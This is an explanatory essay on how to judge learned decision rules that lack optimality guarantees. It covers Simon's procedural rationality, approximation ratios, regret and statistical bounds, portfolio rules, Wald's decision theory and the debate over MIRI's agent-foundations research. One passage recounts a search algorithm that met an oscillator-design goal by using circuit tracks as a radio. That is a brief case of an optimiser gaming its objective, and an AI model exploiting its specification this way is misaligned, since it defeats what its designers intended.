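# Judging learned decision rules that have no guarantee of being optimal

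## Optimal decisions, good procedures and what a guarantee says

A decision rule maps each situation that can come up to an action. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. A shop's habit of reordering milk whenever fewer than twenty cartons remain is a decision rule, and so is the program that steers a warehouse robot. A few rules come with a proof that their choices are the best possible under a stated description of the problem, but most do not. A heuristic is a decision rule or procedure that lacks such a proof but that people use because it tends to work. A learned rule is a decision rule produced by training or automated search against a score. Nearly all learned rules are heuristics, because they are selected only for scoring well.

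Researchers in operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), economics and computer science have had to ask how far to trust rules of this kind. Much of the vocabulary comes from Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and psychology.

### Outcome and process

Simon argued in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rationality". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions and constraints. This depends only on the person's goals and the environment. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so judging it requires looking at how the person reached the decision.

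A guessing experiment that Simon describes shows the difference between substantive and procedural rationality. Subjects see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. Predicting X every time is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does it. People look for a pattern, end up guessing X about as often as it appears, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A subject who always answered X out of boredom would be substantively rational without having deliberated.

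Simon's main example of a substantive solution is the least-cost diet, the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient and keeps calories within limits, given the price and composition of each food. Both the cost and the requirements are weighted sums of the quantities of food, so the problem is a linear program and can be solved exactly. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes the first large test of the simplex method, which solves such problems. The economist George Stigler had no way to find an exact solution, so he devised a heuristic and arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. He gave reasons for thinking that the cost could not fall much further. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators applied Dantzig's new method to the same data, 9 equations in 77 unknowns, and after about 120 man-days found that the optimum, the best result any rule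 could achieve on the problem as modelled, was $39.69. The difference between a rule's result and the optimum on the same case is called the optimality gap. Stigler's was 24 cents, or 0.6%, which nobody could have calculated before the clerks finished.

The other example is the travelling salesman, who must visit every place on a list once and return home by the shortest route. Listing every order would find the optimum, but twenty stops already allow about 60 million billion tours. Simon concluded that computing the optimum was infeasible for all but small problems, and that a theory of rationality for such problems had to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

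That verdict is now only partly true. In 2025 a team solved a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order takes less walking time, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, far too many to check one by one. But nobody still knows an efficient method that works on every instance. Finding one would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

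Simon's distinction between "substantive" and "procedural" concerns outcome and process, and is separate from whether a rule has a guarantee. A guarantee is a proved statement about a rule's performance that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. A quick procedure that seldom finds the optimum can have a guarantee about how far from the optimum its results will be, and a heuristic can find the optimum without any proof that it has done so. The Korean tour, for example, came from LKH, a heuristic code by Keld Helsgaun. By mid-December 2024, three separate runs had produced tours of the same length. The tour was already optimal, but the University of Waterloo team took another two months to prove that no shorter one exists.

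Simon held that people who cannot compute the optimum of their real problem can either simplify the model until its optimum becomes computable, or keep the detail and settle for a satisfactory answer. He regarded both as satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that satisficing, in its plain form, means considering options until one meets a preset level of acceptability. Simon and three co-authors had taken the first approach when they wrote a production-scheduling rule for factories. They treated costs as a quadratic function, though they did not believe costs were really quadratic, and claimed only that the best decision in the model would be a good decision in the factory.

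The optimum keeps a use even where nobody can compute it, because the standard for evaluating a decision need not double as advice on how to make one. (A different standard, bounded optimality, is the best program that a given machine can run in the time it has.)

### How training and search produce a rule

Reinforcement learning starts from a rule with many adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network. At first the numbers are random and so, more or less, are the actions. The rule acts, in a simulator or in the world, and each action earns a reward; for a delivery rule the reward might be minus the minutes driven. After every batch of attempts the training algorithm nudges the numbers, so that actions followed by a higher total reward than expected become more probable in similar situations, and actions followed by a lower one less probable. Thousands or millions of rounds later,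 whatever numbers remain are the rule. In symbols, training looks for numbers $\theta$ that make

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T]$$

large, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of the cases that come up in training.

Automated program search generates variants of a short program, either by random mutation or with a language model. It runs each variant on a set of test cases, scores it, and uses the best scorers to generate the next round. The result is code that a person can read, such as a formula for ranking the possible next stops on a route, but proving something about the formula is much harder than reading it.

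Both loops compare candidates only with one another, not with the optimum. They stop when the score stops rising or the budget runs out, whether the rule they have reached is the best possible or far below it. For small problems, though, where a rule can keep a separate table entry for every combination of situation and action, mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning methods converge to the optimum if training keeps revisiting every entry and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. In problems of practical size, training does not keep revisiting every entry, because it meets most situations once or never.

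### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is exact optimality, such as a proof that no order of visiting these 81,998 bars takes less time than the one found. To prove this without listing the alternatives, the University of Waterloo team relaxed the problem by letting a tour use fractions of roads. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and because every real tour is also a relaxed one, no real tour can be shorter than its solution. The team then added restrictions that ruled out more and more of the fractional solutions, which raised this lower limit towards the length of the tour it had found. Such a proof is useful even before it is complete. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that in June 2003 researchers had a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden measuring 855,597 units and a proof that no tour could measure less than 855,528. The tour was therefore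 at most 69 units too long. Eleven months later the limit reached 855,597, which proved the tour optimal.

An exactly optimal solution is optimal only for the model and its data. The Korean proof applies to a table of estimated walking times and doesn't account for a closed footpath. Dantzig once had a computer plan his diet, and the optimal menu included 500 gallons of vinegar because the data listed vinegar as containing no water.

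An approximation ratio is a proved limit on how many times worse than the optimum a rule's result can be. Whereas the Korean and Swedish proofs each concern a single answer, a ratio covers a rule on every case of a stated type. Example: this method never returns a tour more than twice as long as the shortest. Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026), in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*, give the standard argument, which is short enough to follow in full:

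1. Find the cheapest set of links that connects all the places (a minimum spanning tree). Removing one link from the shortest tour leaves a set of links that still connects everything, so the tree is no longer than the shortest tour.
2. Use every link of the tree twice. There is now a round trip through all the places, at most twice as long as the shortest tour.
3. Follow the round trip, but skip any place already visited and go straight to the next new one. If a direct journey is never longer than a detour, skipping cannot lengthen the trip.

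Step 3 uses the condition, which is called the triangle inequality. Without it, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed ratio unless P equals NP. Assuming it, Nicos Christofides lowered the guaranteed ratio from 2 to 3/2 in 1976, the year of Simon's paper. Progress since then has been slow. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, got below 3/2 by a margin they proved to be greater than $10^{-36}$. Narrower conditions allow better ratios. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, prove a ratio of 89/64, about 1.39, for the case where distance is the number of links between two points in a network.

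Some guaranteed ratios cannot be improved by any efficient method unless P equals NP. Suppose we want to choose the fewest junctions in a network so that every link has a chosen junction at one end or both. If we repeatedly pick a link with neither end chosen and choose both ends, we never use more than twice the minimum number of junctions. In September 2026, OpenAI's models proved that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

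An approximation ratio bounds an algorithm's worst case and is a poor guide to its typical performance. A ratio of 3/2 allows tours up to 50% longer than the shortest one, but LKH, which has no comparable guarantee, found the shortest tour of the Korean bars.

Regret is the total value lost over time relative to the best rule in a stated comparison class, and a regret bound is a proved limit on it. Suppose a driver must pick one of ten routes every morning for 1,000 days, and each route has a daily cost between 0 and 1 that becomes visible in the evening. A well-known method keeps a weight for each route, shrinks the weights of routes that did badly, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. With $N$ routes and $T$ days, its expected regret against the best single route is at most

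$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N},$$

which comes to about 34 here, or 0.034 a day. Example, then: over 1,000 days the driver will lose on average no more than 34 units against the best fixed route. The remarkable part is that the costs need follow no pattern or probability distribution. The bound is conditional on the range of the costs, on seeing the cost of the nine routes not taken, and above all on the comparison class. If all ten routes are terrible, a driver with almost no regret still has a terrible commute. The comparison also holds the recorded costs fixed, so it ignores any way in which a different choice on Monday would have changed the traffic on Tuesday.

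The last kind of guarantee is a statistical bound from a sample. For example, if a rule succeeds on 930 of 1,000 test cases, then with 95% confidence its true success rate is at least 89%. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true rate lies more than $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2 \times 1000)}$, about 0.039, below the observed one in at most 5% of samples. The bound requires no knowledge of how the rule works inside, which makes it the natural choice for a neural network. However, the test cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the rule will later face, and the rule must be final before anyone draws them. A developer who tries fifty versions on the same 1,000 cases and reports the best can no longer claim this guarantee. The bound also doesn't show how close the rule is to the optimum, since a success rate of 89% may be excellent or poor depending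 on what was achievable.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a rule reliable may mean that it does well on average, in the worst few percent of cases, in every case, or when conditions change. These meanings can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A delivery firm compares a learned routing rule with Christofides' method, and on each of 100 days it records how much longer each rule's route is than the shortest possible route. The learned rule's route is 1% longer on 95 days, 20% longer on four, and 125% longer on one. Then a bridge closes and the firm measures both rules again.

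| Meaning of "reliable" | The firm's requirement | Learned rule | Christofides' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on average | Mean excess of 5% or less | 3% (passes) | 9.5% (fails) |
| Good in the worst cases | Mean excess of 20% or less on the worst 5% of days | 41% (fails) | 19% (passes) |
| Good in every case | Never more than 50% over | 125% on one day (fails) | 50% at most, by proof (passes) |
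| Good when conditions change | Mean excess of 15% or less after the bridge closes | 30% (fails) | 10% (passes) |

A firm that looked only at the first row would choose the learned rule, and it would be right to if the only cost of a few long days were overtime. The second row gives a tail average (often CVaR, for conditional value at risk), which is the average result over a stated worst fraction of cases. It matters most where the damage is very uneven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, because most of their failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Rare bad days are also easy to miss. A 20-day trial would miss a one-in-a-hundred day about 82% of the time.

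Testing can refute the claim in the third row, as the single bad day did, but cannot prove it. If the learned rule had gone 100 days without breaking the 50% limit, the firm could have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. A claim about every case needs a proof, or a list of cases short enough to check completely.

Engineers usually call the fourth property robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when operating conditions depart from normal, and distinguishes it from consistency, which is whether repeated runs under identical conditions behave alike. The learned rule in the example could be consistent and still send the van to the closed bridge every morning. A guarantee still applies after a change if its assumptions still hold. A statistical bound from the 100 days no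 longer applies once the bridge closes, because the new days come from a different distribution. The 3/2 ratio still holds, because the shortest road distances satisfy the triangle inequality even without the bridge. It would fail if the city made half its streets one-way, because Christofides' proof also assumes that the journey from A to B is as long as the journey back.

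## Checking whether a guarantee applies to the real problem

Christofides' ratio holds only if, among other conditions, the distance between two places is the same in both directions, which anyone can check with a street map. Many guarantees rest on assumptions that are harder to check, such as the range of next month's demand, and some rest on assumptions that the people who proved them know to be false. Such a guarantee may still be worth having, depending on how far the real problem departs from the model and how much worse the rule performs as a result.

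### The factory production rule

Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani, John Muth and Herbert Simon knew that the assumption behind their production-scheduling rule was false. A factory has to decide at intervals how much to produce, and each decision affects later ones because unsold goods carry over. Dynamic programming solves such linked decisions exactly by working back from the last period and finding the best action for every possible combination of stock, workforce and demand. The number of combinations grows so fast that Simon thought a general algorithm would be no solution to the factory's problem.

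The four therefore treated every cost as quadratic. Holding too much or too little stock, for example, costs an amount proportional to the square of the distance from a target. A quadratic function reaches its minimum where its slope is zero, and the slope is a linear function, so finding the best plan means solving linear equations. The result is a formula that sets production to a weighted sum of quantities such as current stock and forecast sales. Quadratic costs also reduced the data that the factory had to collect. The best decision depends on the average forecast and not on how widely demand might vary around it, so nobody had to estimate the spread. (Better forecasts would still have lowered costs.)

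Simon called the rule's decisions acceptable, meaning better than the factory would have made without it. He added that users had to justify the quadratic approximation anew for each application. The proof of optimality doesn't establish that the decisions are better or that the approximation is justified. To find out whether the rule improves on the factory's previous practice, someone has to compare the two using the factory's real costs.

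Simon offered two ways to handle an intractable problem. One is to simplify the model until the best solution can be found, so that any error comes from the simplification. The other is to keep the detail, which describes the problem more accurately but makes the search for a solution worse. Most learned rules take the second approach, since training often runs in an elaborate simulator and ends without a proof. A proof of optimality rules out only search error, so it cannot show which approach works better on the real problem.

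### A stocking decision

An invented shop shows how large the modelling error can be. Every morning the manager orders a perishable product. Each unit short costs 4 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 1. One more unit saves 4 if demand turns out higher than the order and wastes 1 if it doesn't, so the manager should keep raising the order $q$ until

$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8.$$

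If demand is uniform between $a$ and $b$, the best order is $a + 0.8(b-a)$, and any order within the range has an expected cost of

$$C(q) = \frac{4(b-q)^2 + (q-a)^2}{2(b-a)}.$$

The manager believes that demand is uniform between 80 and 120 units. If that is right, the optimal order is 112 units, at an expected cost of 16. A colleague uses a cruder rule and always orders 30% more than average demand, which is 130 units. Under the manager's belief, that order leaves 30 units unsold on an average day, at an expected cost of 30, nearly twice as much.

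Now suppose that demand is really uniform on 40 to 160. The average is still 100, so neither the manager nor the colleague changes their order. The manager's 112 units now cost 60 a day and the colleague's 130 cost 48.75. The optimum is 136 units, at a cost of 48. The manager's order, which has the proof, therefore costs 25% more than the optimum, while the colleague's crude one costs less than 2% more.

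In this example the crude rule wins because 30% was chosen for illustration, to land near 136.

A colleague who added 5% would order 105 units and do worse than the manager in both cases, at a cost of 19 under the narrow range and 68 under the wide one. So the example doesn't support crude rules in general. Even the 30% rule is the better choice only if the manager thinks the wide range is more than 55% likely.

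If the manager had used the quadratic approximation, which replaces the real costs with the square of the error, the best order would have appeared to be the average, 100 units, whatever the spread. That order costs 25 under the narrow range and 75 under the wide one. The approximation is a poor fit for this shop because it treats a unit short and a unit over alike, when one costs four times as much as the other.

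### Equal weights against fitted portfolios

In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the portfolio weights that give the best trade-off between average return and variance. These weights are optimal if the investor knows the true average returns, variances and covariances of the assets, but real investors estimate these quantities from past returns.

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested how useful the theorem is when its inputs are estimated. They compared 14 models, consisting of Markowitz's and extensions meant to handle estimation error, with the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N across seven datasets of monthly returns.

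An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), *1/N*, describes the procedure in detail. The datasets included American sector and industry portfolios, national stock indexes, and portfolios of shares grouped by company size and value. For each month, the three economists fitted every model to the previous 120 months and recorded its portfolio's return in the following month. They scored each series of returns by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. On the sector data, Markowitz weights fitted with hindsight to the whole period had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for equal weights and 0.08 for Markowitz weights fitted only to past data.

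A small error in the inputs can produce a large error in the weights. In an example from the draft, two assets each return 8% a year on average with 20% volatility, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The optimal split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first average at 9%, the formula gives a weight of 635% to the first asset and -535% to the second. A one-point error in the estimate is ordinary, because ten years of returns leave a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points on the difference between the two averages.

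DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data an investor would need. If only the average returns are unknown, Markowitz weights fitted to $M$ months of data can expect to beat equal weights when

$$M > \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_{1/N}^2},$$

where $S_*$ is the true Sharpe ratio of the optimal portfolio and $S_{1/N}$ that of equal weights. With 25 assets and monthly ratios of, say, 0.20 and 0.15, this comes to 1,429 months, or 119 years. Once the investor also has to estimate the variances and covariances, the requirement grows. For values typical of the American stock market, they put it at about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50.

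Defenders of optimisation blame the inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that short rolling samples give implausible expected returns, and that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when investors use longer samples. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that even modest forecasting ability makes Markowitz's approach worthwhile. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) recounts another objection, that the design of the original comparison put optimisation at a disadvantage. When researchers made the Markowitz portfolio aim for the same expected return as equal weights, it outperformed them on most of the datasets. Despite these objections, the 2009 result still holds for investors who have ten years of returns and no other source of forecasts. DeMiguel and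 colleagues had offered 1/N as a benchmark rather than as advice to investors.

Retests have been somewhat more favourable to optimised portfolios. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023 and again found no model that wins everywhere. But the number of statistically significant wins on the Sharpe ratio rose from 5 to 19 out of 72 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven at the paper's 10% threshold. Longer samples sometimes helped a great deal. On the industry data, the plain Markowitz portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.06 with a 120-month window and 0.39 with a window that included all earlier months, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. On the sector data, it still lost to equal weights even with the longer window.

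The choice of dataset may matter too. In an undated working paper, Li warns that tests on a small number of datasets are open to selection bias. To check for this bias, Li compares 1/N with 13 optimising rules that earlier authors had presented as better, and proposes judging each rule by its combined performance across many datasets.

Equal weighting has a guarantee of its own, under a narrow condition. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) proves that equal weights give the lowest possible variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. Roughly, each asset must contribute equally to the total risk. Many real datasets come close, which helps to explain why a rule that ignores the data is so hard to beat. (The other part of the explanation is that a rule with nothing to estimate has no estimation error.)

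### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, used the term "small world" for the simplified setting in which a person can carry out an exact analysis. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two possible states of the egg, good or rotten, and three actions, the cook can list all six consequences, assign probabilities and values, and choose the action with the highest expected value.

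Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses in this way. He also thought it absurd to apply the method to a whole life, and impossible for people to apply it fully even to a picnic or a game of chess. People have to choose a small world, a simplified version of the problem, and optimise within it. He could give no general rule for choosing one well, so he left the choice to judgement and experience.

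The small world usually leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Savage's 1967 remark that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The shop manager's small world included only one distribution of demand, and Markowitz's included only one set of average returns. In both cases, the trouble came from a possibility the small world left out.

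### Judging a rule in every state thought possible

Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, developed from 1939 to 1950, lets the decision maker include more of these possibilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the basic steps in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The decision maker lists every state of the world they consider possible, works out how each action would do in each state, and then discards any action that is dominated, meaning that some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

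Usually several actions survive, because different actions are best in different states. There are three common ways of choosing among them:

- Give each state a probability and minimise the average cost.
- Minimise the worst cost in any state (minimax).
- Minimise the largest regret (minimax regret). Regret here is the extra cost of an action over the best action in the same state, for a single decision and not as a total over time.

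The shop's problem has two states, the narrow range and the wide one, and the three criteria lead to different orders.

| Order | Cost if demand is 80–120 | Cost if demand is 40–160 | Largest regret | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 16 | 60 | 12 | A manager certain of the narrow range |
| 118 | 18.25 | 54.75 | 6.75 | One who thinks the ranges equally likely |
| 121 | 21 | 52.69 | 5 | One who minimises the largest regret |
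| 130 | 30 | 48.75 | 14 | The colleague who adds 30% |
| 136 | 36 | 48 | 20 | One who minimises the worst cost |

The colleague's 130 units have a lower worst-case cost than the manager's 112, but a higher maximum regret. No theorem determines which criterion to use. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to optimal whatever the true state is. Savage, who proposed minimax regret, had criticised minimax, which minimises the worst-case cost, as too pessimistic.

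The result also depends on the list of states, which the decision maker has to write in advance. If the list is too short, good actions look dominated. For example, a manager who admits only the narrow range will reject ordering 130 units, because ordering 112 costs less in that range. If the list is too long, the decision maker fails to use what they know. A manager who treats every fixed demand from 0 to 1,000 as possible and minimises the worst cost will order 800 units of a product that sells about 100 a day.

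More data of the same kind will not always narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose 70% of a clinic's patients answer a follow-up survey and 80% of those have recovered. The share of all patients who have recovered then lies anywhere from 56% (if none of the others recovered) to 86% (if all of them did). A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would still leave a gap of 30 points. Analysts often settle on a single figure of 80% by assuming that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as those who answered, but nothing in the survey supports that assumption.

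Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, apply Wald's approach to prediction algorithms. Machine-learning researchers usually train an algorithm on one part of their data and score it on another part or on a competition's test set. Dominitz and Manski object that the score reflects one training sample and one population. They want to evaluate the algorithm's average performance over all the training samples it might have had, in every state, including states where the future population differs from the one that supplied the data.

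In Dominitz and Manski's example, a doctor must decide whether to refer a woman with liver cirrhosis to a specialist. Referral is better if the probability that her disease is severe exceeds 40%. The doctor estimates that probability from the records of similar women and men, and must choose how much weight to give the men's records. Dominitz and Manski assume that the true probability for women is between 20% and 60%, and that the probability for men is within 10 percentage points of it. For each state in a grid, they simulated 20,000 samples, counted how often the estimate led to the wrong decision, and multiplied that frequency by the loss from the mistake. The largest result over the grid is the maximum regret.

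With records of 5 women and 15 men, using the women's records alone gives a maximum regret of 0.065, on a scale where leaving a mild case untreated is worth 1 and leaving a severe case untreated is worth 0. Counting both sexes equally gives 0.051. The best weighting, 86% on women's records and 14% on men's, gives 0.034. Dominitz and Manski warn that a weight picked by ordinary test-set scoring could have nearly twice the minimum regret, but they did not measure how often such scoring picks a poor weight.

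The approach has two drawbacks for someone who must rely on a learned rule. First, it takes a lot of computing time. Although the cirrhosis rule has only one adjustable number, testing each weight on a 50 by 50 grid of states, with 20,000 samples per state, takes 50 million simulated datasets. Nobody can retrain a large neural network that often, and Dominitz and Manski accept that problems with many variables will be hard. Second, *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) explains that Wald's theory judges a procedure by averaging over all possible training samples, whereas a hospital that has bought one rule, trained on one sample, also needs to know how that rule performs. The hospital can still use the main idea by simulating the rule in a handful of plausible states and recording how far it falls short of the best available action in each.

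### Questions to ask of a guarantee

1. What quantity does the proof concern? Holt and his colleagues optimised a factory's total output, and had to find other means of turning the total into schedules for individual products.
2. Which inputs does the proof treat as known? For each one that somebody estimated, shift it by its likely error and see whether the recommended action changes. An investor whose formula jumps from 50% to 635% should not trust the formula with those data.
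3. Could the available data show that an assumption is false? A single day's demand of 130 would refute the range of 80 to 120. No number of completed surveys can refute an assumption about the people who never reply.
4. What does a plausible failure cost? The shop manager needs a minute to put the wider range into the formula and see the expected cost rise from 16 to 60.
5. What would protection cost if the assumption turned out to be true? Ordering 121 units costs 5 more than the optimum under the narrow range, and saves about 7 compared with 112 under the wide one.
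6. How soon would a failure show? If demand really runs from 40 to 160, two days in three fall outside the believed range, so a shop that records unmet requests as well as sales has a 96% chance of finding out within three days. An investor may need decades to learn that an estimated average was wrong.
7. Can the user depend less on the assumption? Simon lists four ways of coping with uncertain forecasts: collect better data, hold buffers such as stock or insurance, make the outcome less sensitive to what competitors do, and look for more options when all the known ones are risky.

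## Deciding whether to insist on a guarantee

Most learned rules have no guarantee. A decision-maker can reject such a rule until someone proves a guarantee for it, or accept test results instead. Rejecting it leaves the existing rule in use, and that rule may be worse. A proof may take years, and it may cover only a weaker rule that is easier to analyse.

Researchers have debated whether to insist on a guarantee most fully for AI systems more capable than people, where a single mistake might be impossible to undo. Much of the argument also applies to less capable rules, though lower stakes can justify doing without a guarantee.

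### The case for insisting

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out a research programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. They thought that when mistakes can cost lives, it is not enough to test a system extensively and have a gut feeling that it will keep working outside the test environment.

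A search algorithm was once set the task of designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. Proofs have the same limitation as tests here, since a proof about a circuit without radio waves would not have covered the trick either.

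Soares and Fallenstein ask for a formal understanding with two parts, a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the practical system can be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can start now. They compare this to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

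The chess analogy is a better argument for developing a theory of the problem than for insisting on a guarantee. Russell and Subramanian observed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that, 45 years after Shannon, there was still little theory for designing or analysing strong chess programs, and that builders of AI systems often had to rely on trial and error.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has a learning-theoretic research agenda for finding regret bounds for agents that must learn about an unknown environment while acting in it. If the reward really measures what people want, a regret bound also limits how badly the agent can serve them. Kosoy gives three reasons for rigour: there may be only one attempt, nobody can tell without a theory whether experiments on weak systems carry over to strong ones, and the stakes are enormous. The finished system may still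 use heuristics, as long as their failure would make it less capable but not less safe.

Irreversible mistakes make regret bounds hard to prove. Suppose that one of two buttons causes a permanent disaster and the agent has no way to tell which before pressing one. Any method of choosing, including a coin toss, has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of the two possible worlds, so no algorithm can have a useful regret bound that covers both. Kosoy proves a bound for an agent that can hand control to a human adviser, but the proof assumes that the adviser never causes a disaster and sometimes takes the best action.

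The most capable systems are neural networks, for which nobody has proved bounds of this kind. Kosoy thinks they probably satisfy some anyway. In Kosoy's view, any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm has a Bayesian regret that shrinks towards zero for some natural prior. A prior assigns a starting probability to each possible environment, and Bayesian regret is how much worse an agent does, on average under those probabilities, than one that knew the true environment from the start. For deep learning, mathematicians cannot yet state the right prior or the rate of shrinkage, although they have partial results for small networks. If Kosoy is right, mathematicians simply haven't yet proved a guarantee that the networks already satisfy. This is little help to a hospital choosing a rule this year, because it cannot check whether its patients meet the conditions of a theorem that nobody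 has stated.

### Doubts about what the theory would deliver

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a sceptical assessment of MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design". Dewey agreed that the stakes were high and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but doubted that better theories would apply to real systems. Dewey's main example, which Rice and Manheim quote in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. AIXI is too demanding for any computer to run, and it does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the programme, and saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Dewey estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of the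 research would help significantly, but still favoured funding some of it.

Nate Soares replied that MIRI had never expected an advanced system to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. It wanted to avoid small early design choices that become very hard to correct. Soares compared them to the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. Soares's argument supports understanding a system before building it, which is a weaker requirement than proving how well it will perform.

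Rice and Manheim found that people on both sides were often arguing about different claims, and separated four of them.

| Argument for the research | What it would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights, with no claim to priority | It could speed up AI more than it improves safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts, and an inexact theory may be too weak to help |
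| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one agent that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, however its makers built it | The same objections, against a more ambitious goal |

Only precise specification and prediction come close to offering a guarantee. Precise specification requires a theory for building at least one agent from scratch, while prediction requires a theory that applies to all agents. Someone judging a learned rule that other people trained needs prediction, because a theory for building a different agent may not apply to this one. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although the AI safety researcher John Wentworth was working towards it.

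In a comment on Cole Wyeth's 2025 post *Modeling versus Implementation*, Manheim explains that MIRI gave up the programme largely because the conceptual work was so slow. As systems based on large language models developed, its researchers stopped believing they could build reliable alternatives soon enough. Anyone who insists on a guarantee should therefore consider what other people will deploy in the meantime.

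### The best program for a given machine

An ideal agent with unlimited time to think is a poor standard for judging a real one. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long. Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality instead, because a real program can meet that standard.

To define this, let $f$ be a function from everything the agent has observed so far to its next action. Let $p(E)$ be the probability of environment $E$, and let $U$ be the value of the resulting history. A perfectly rational agent follows

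$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} \sum_E p(E)\, U(\text{effects}(f, E)).$$

The maximum covers every function, including those that no machine could compute before the next event. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_E p(E)\, U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the behaviour that results when it runs program $l$, delays included. Because the set is finite, a best program always exists. Finding it is another matter: a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs.

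Russell and Subramanian prove that they can find the best program for a simple case, a machine that reads the addresses on letters. The machine has several recognition procedures, each with a known running time and quality, and must act before the next letter arrives. If the arrival time is known, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, the best program is the procedure that maximizes quality minus $c$ times running time.

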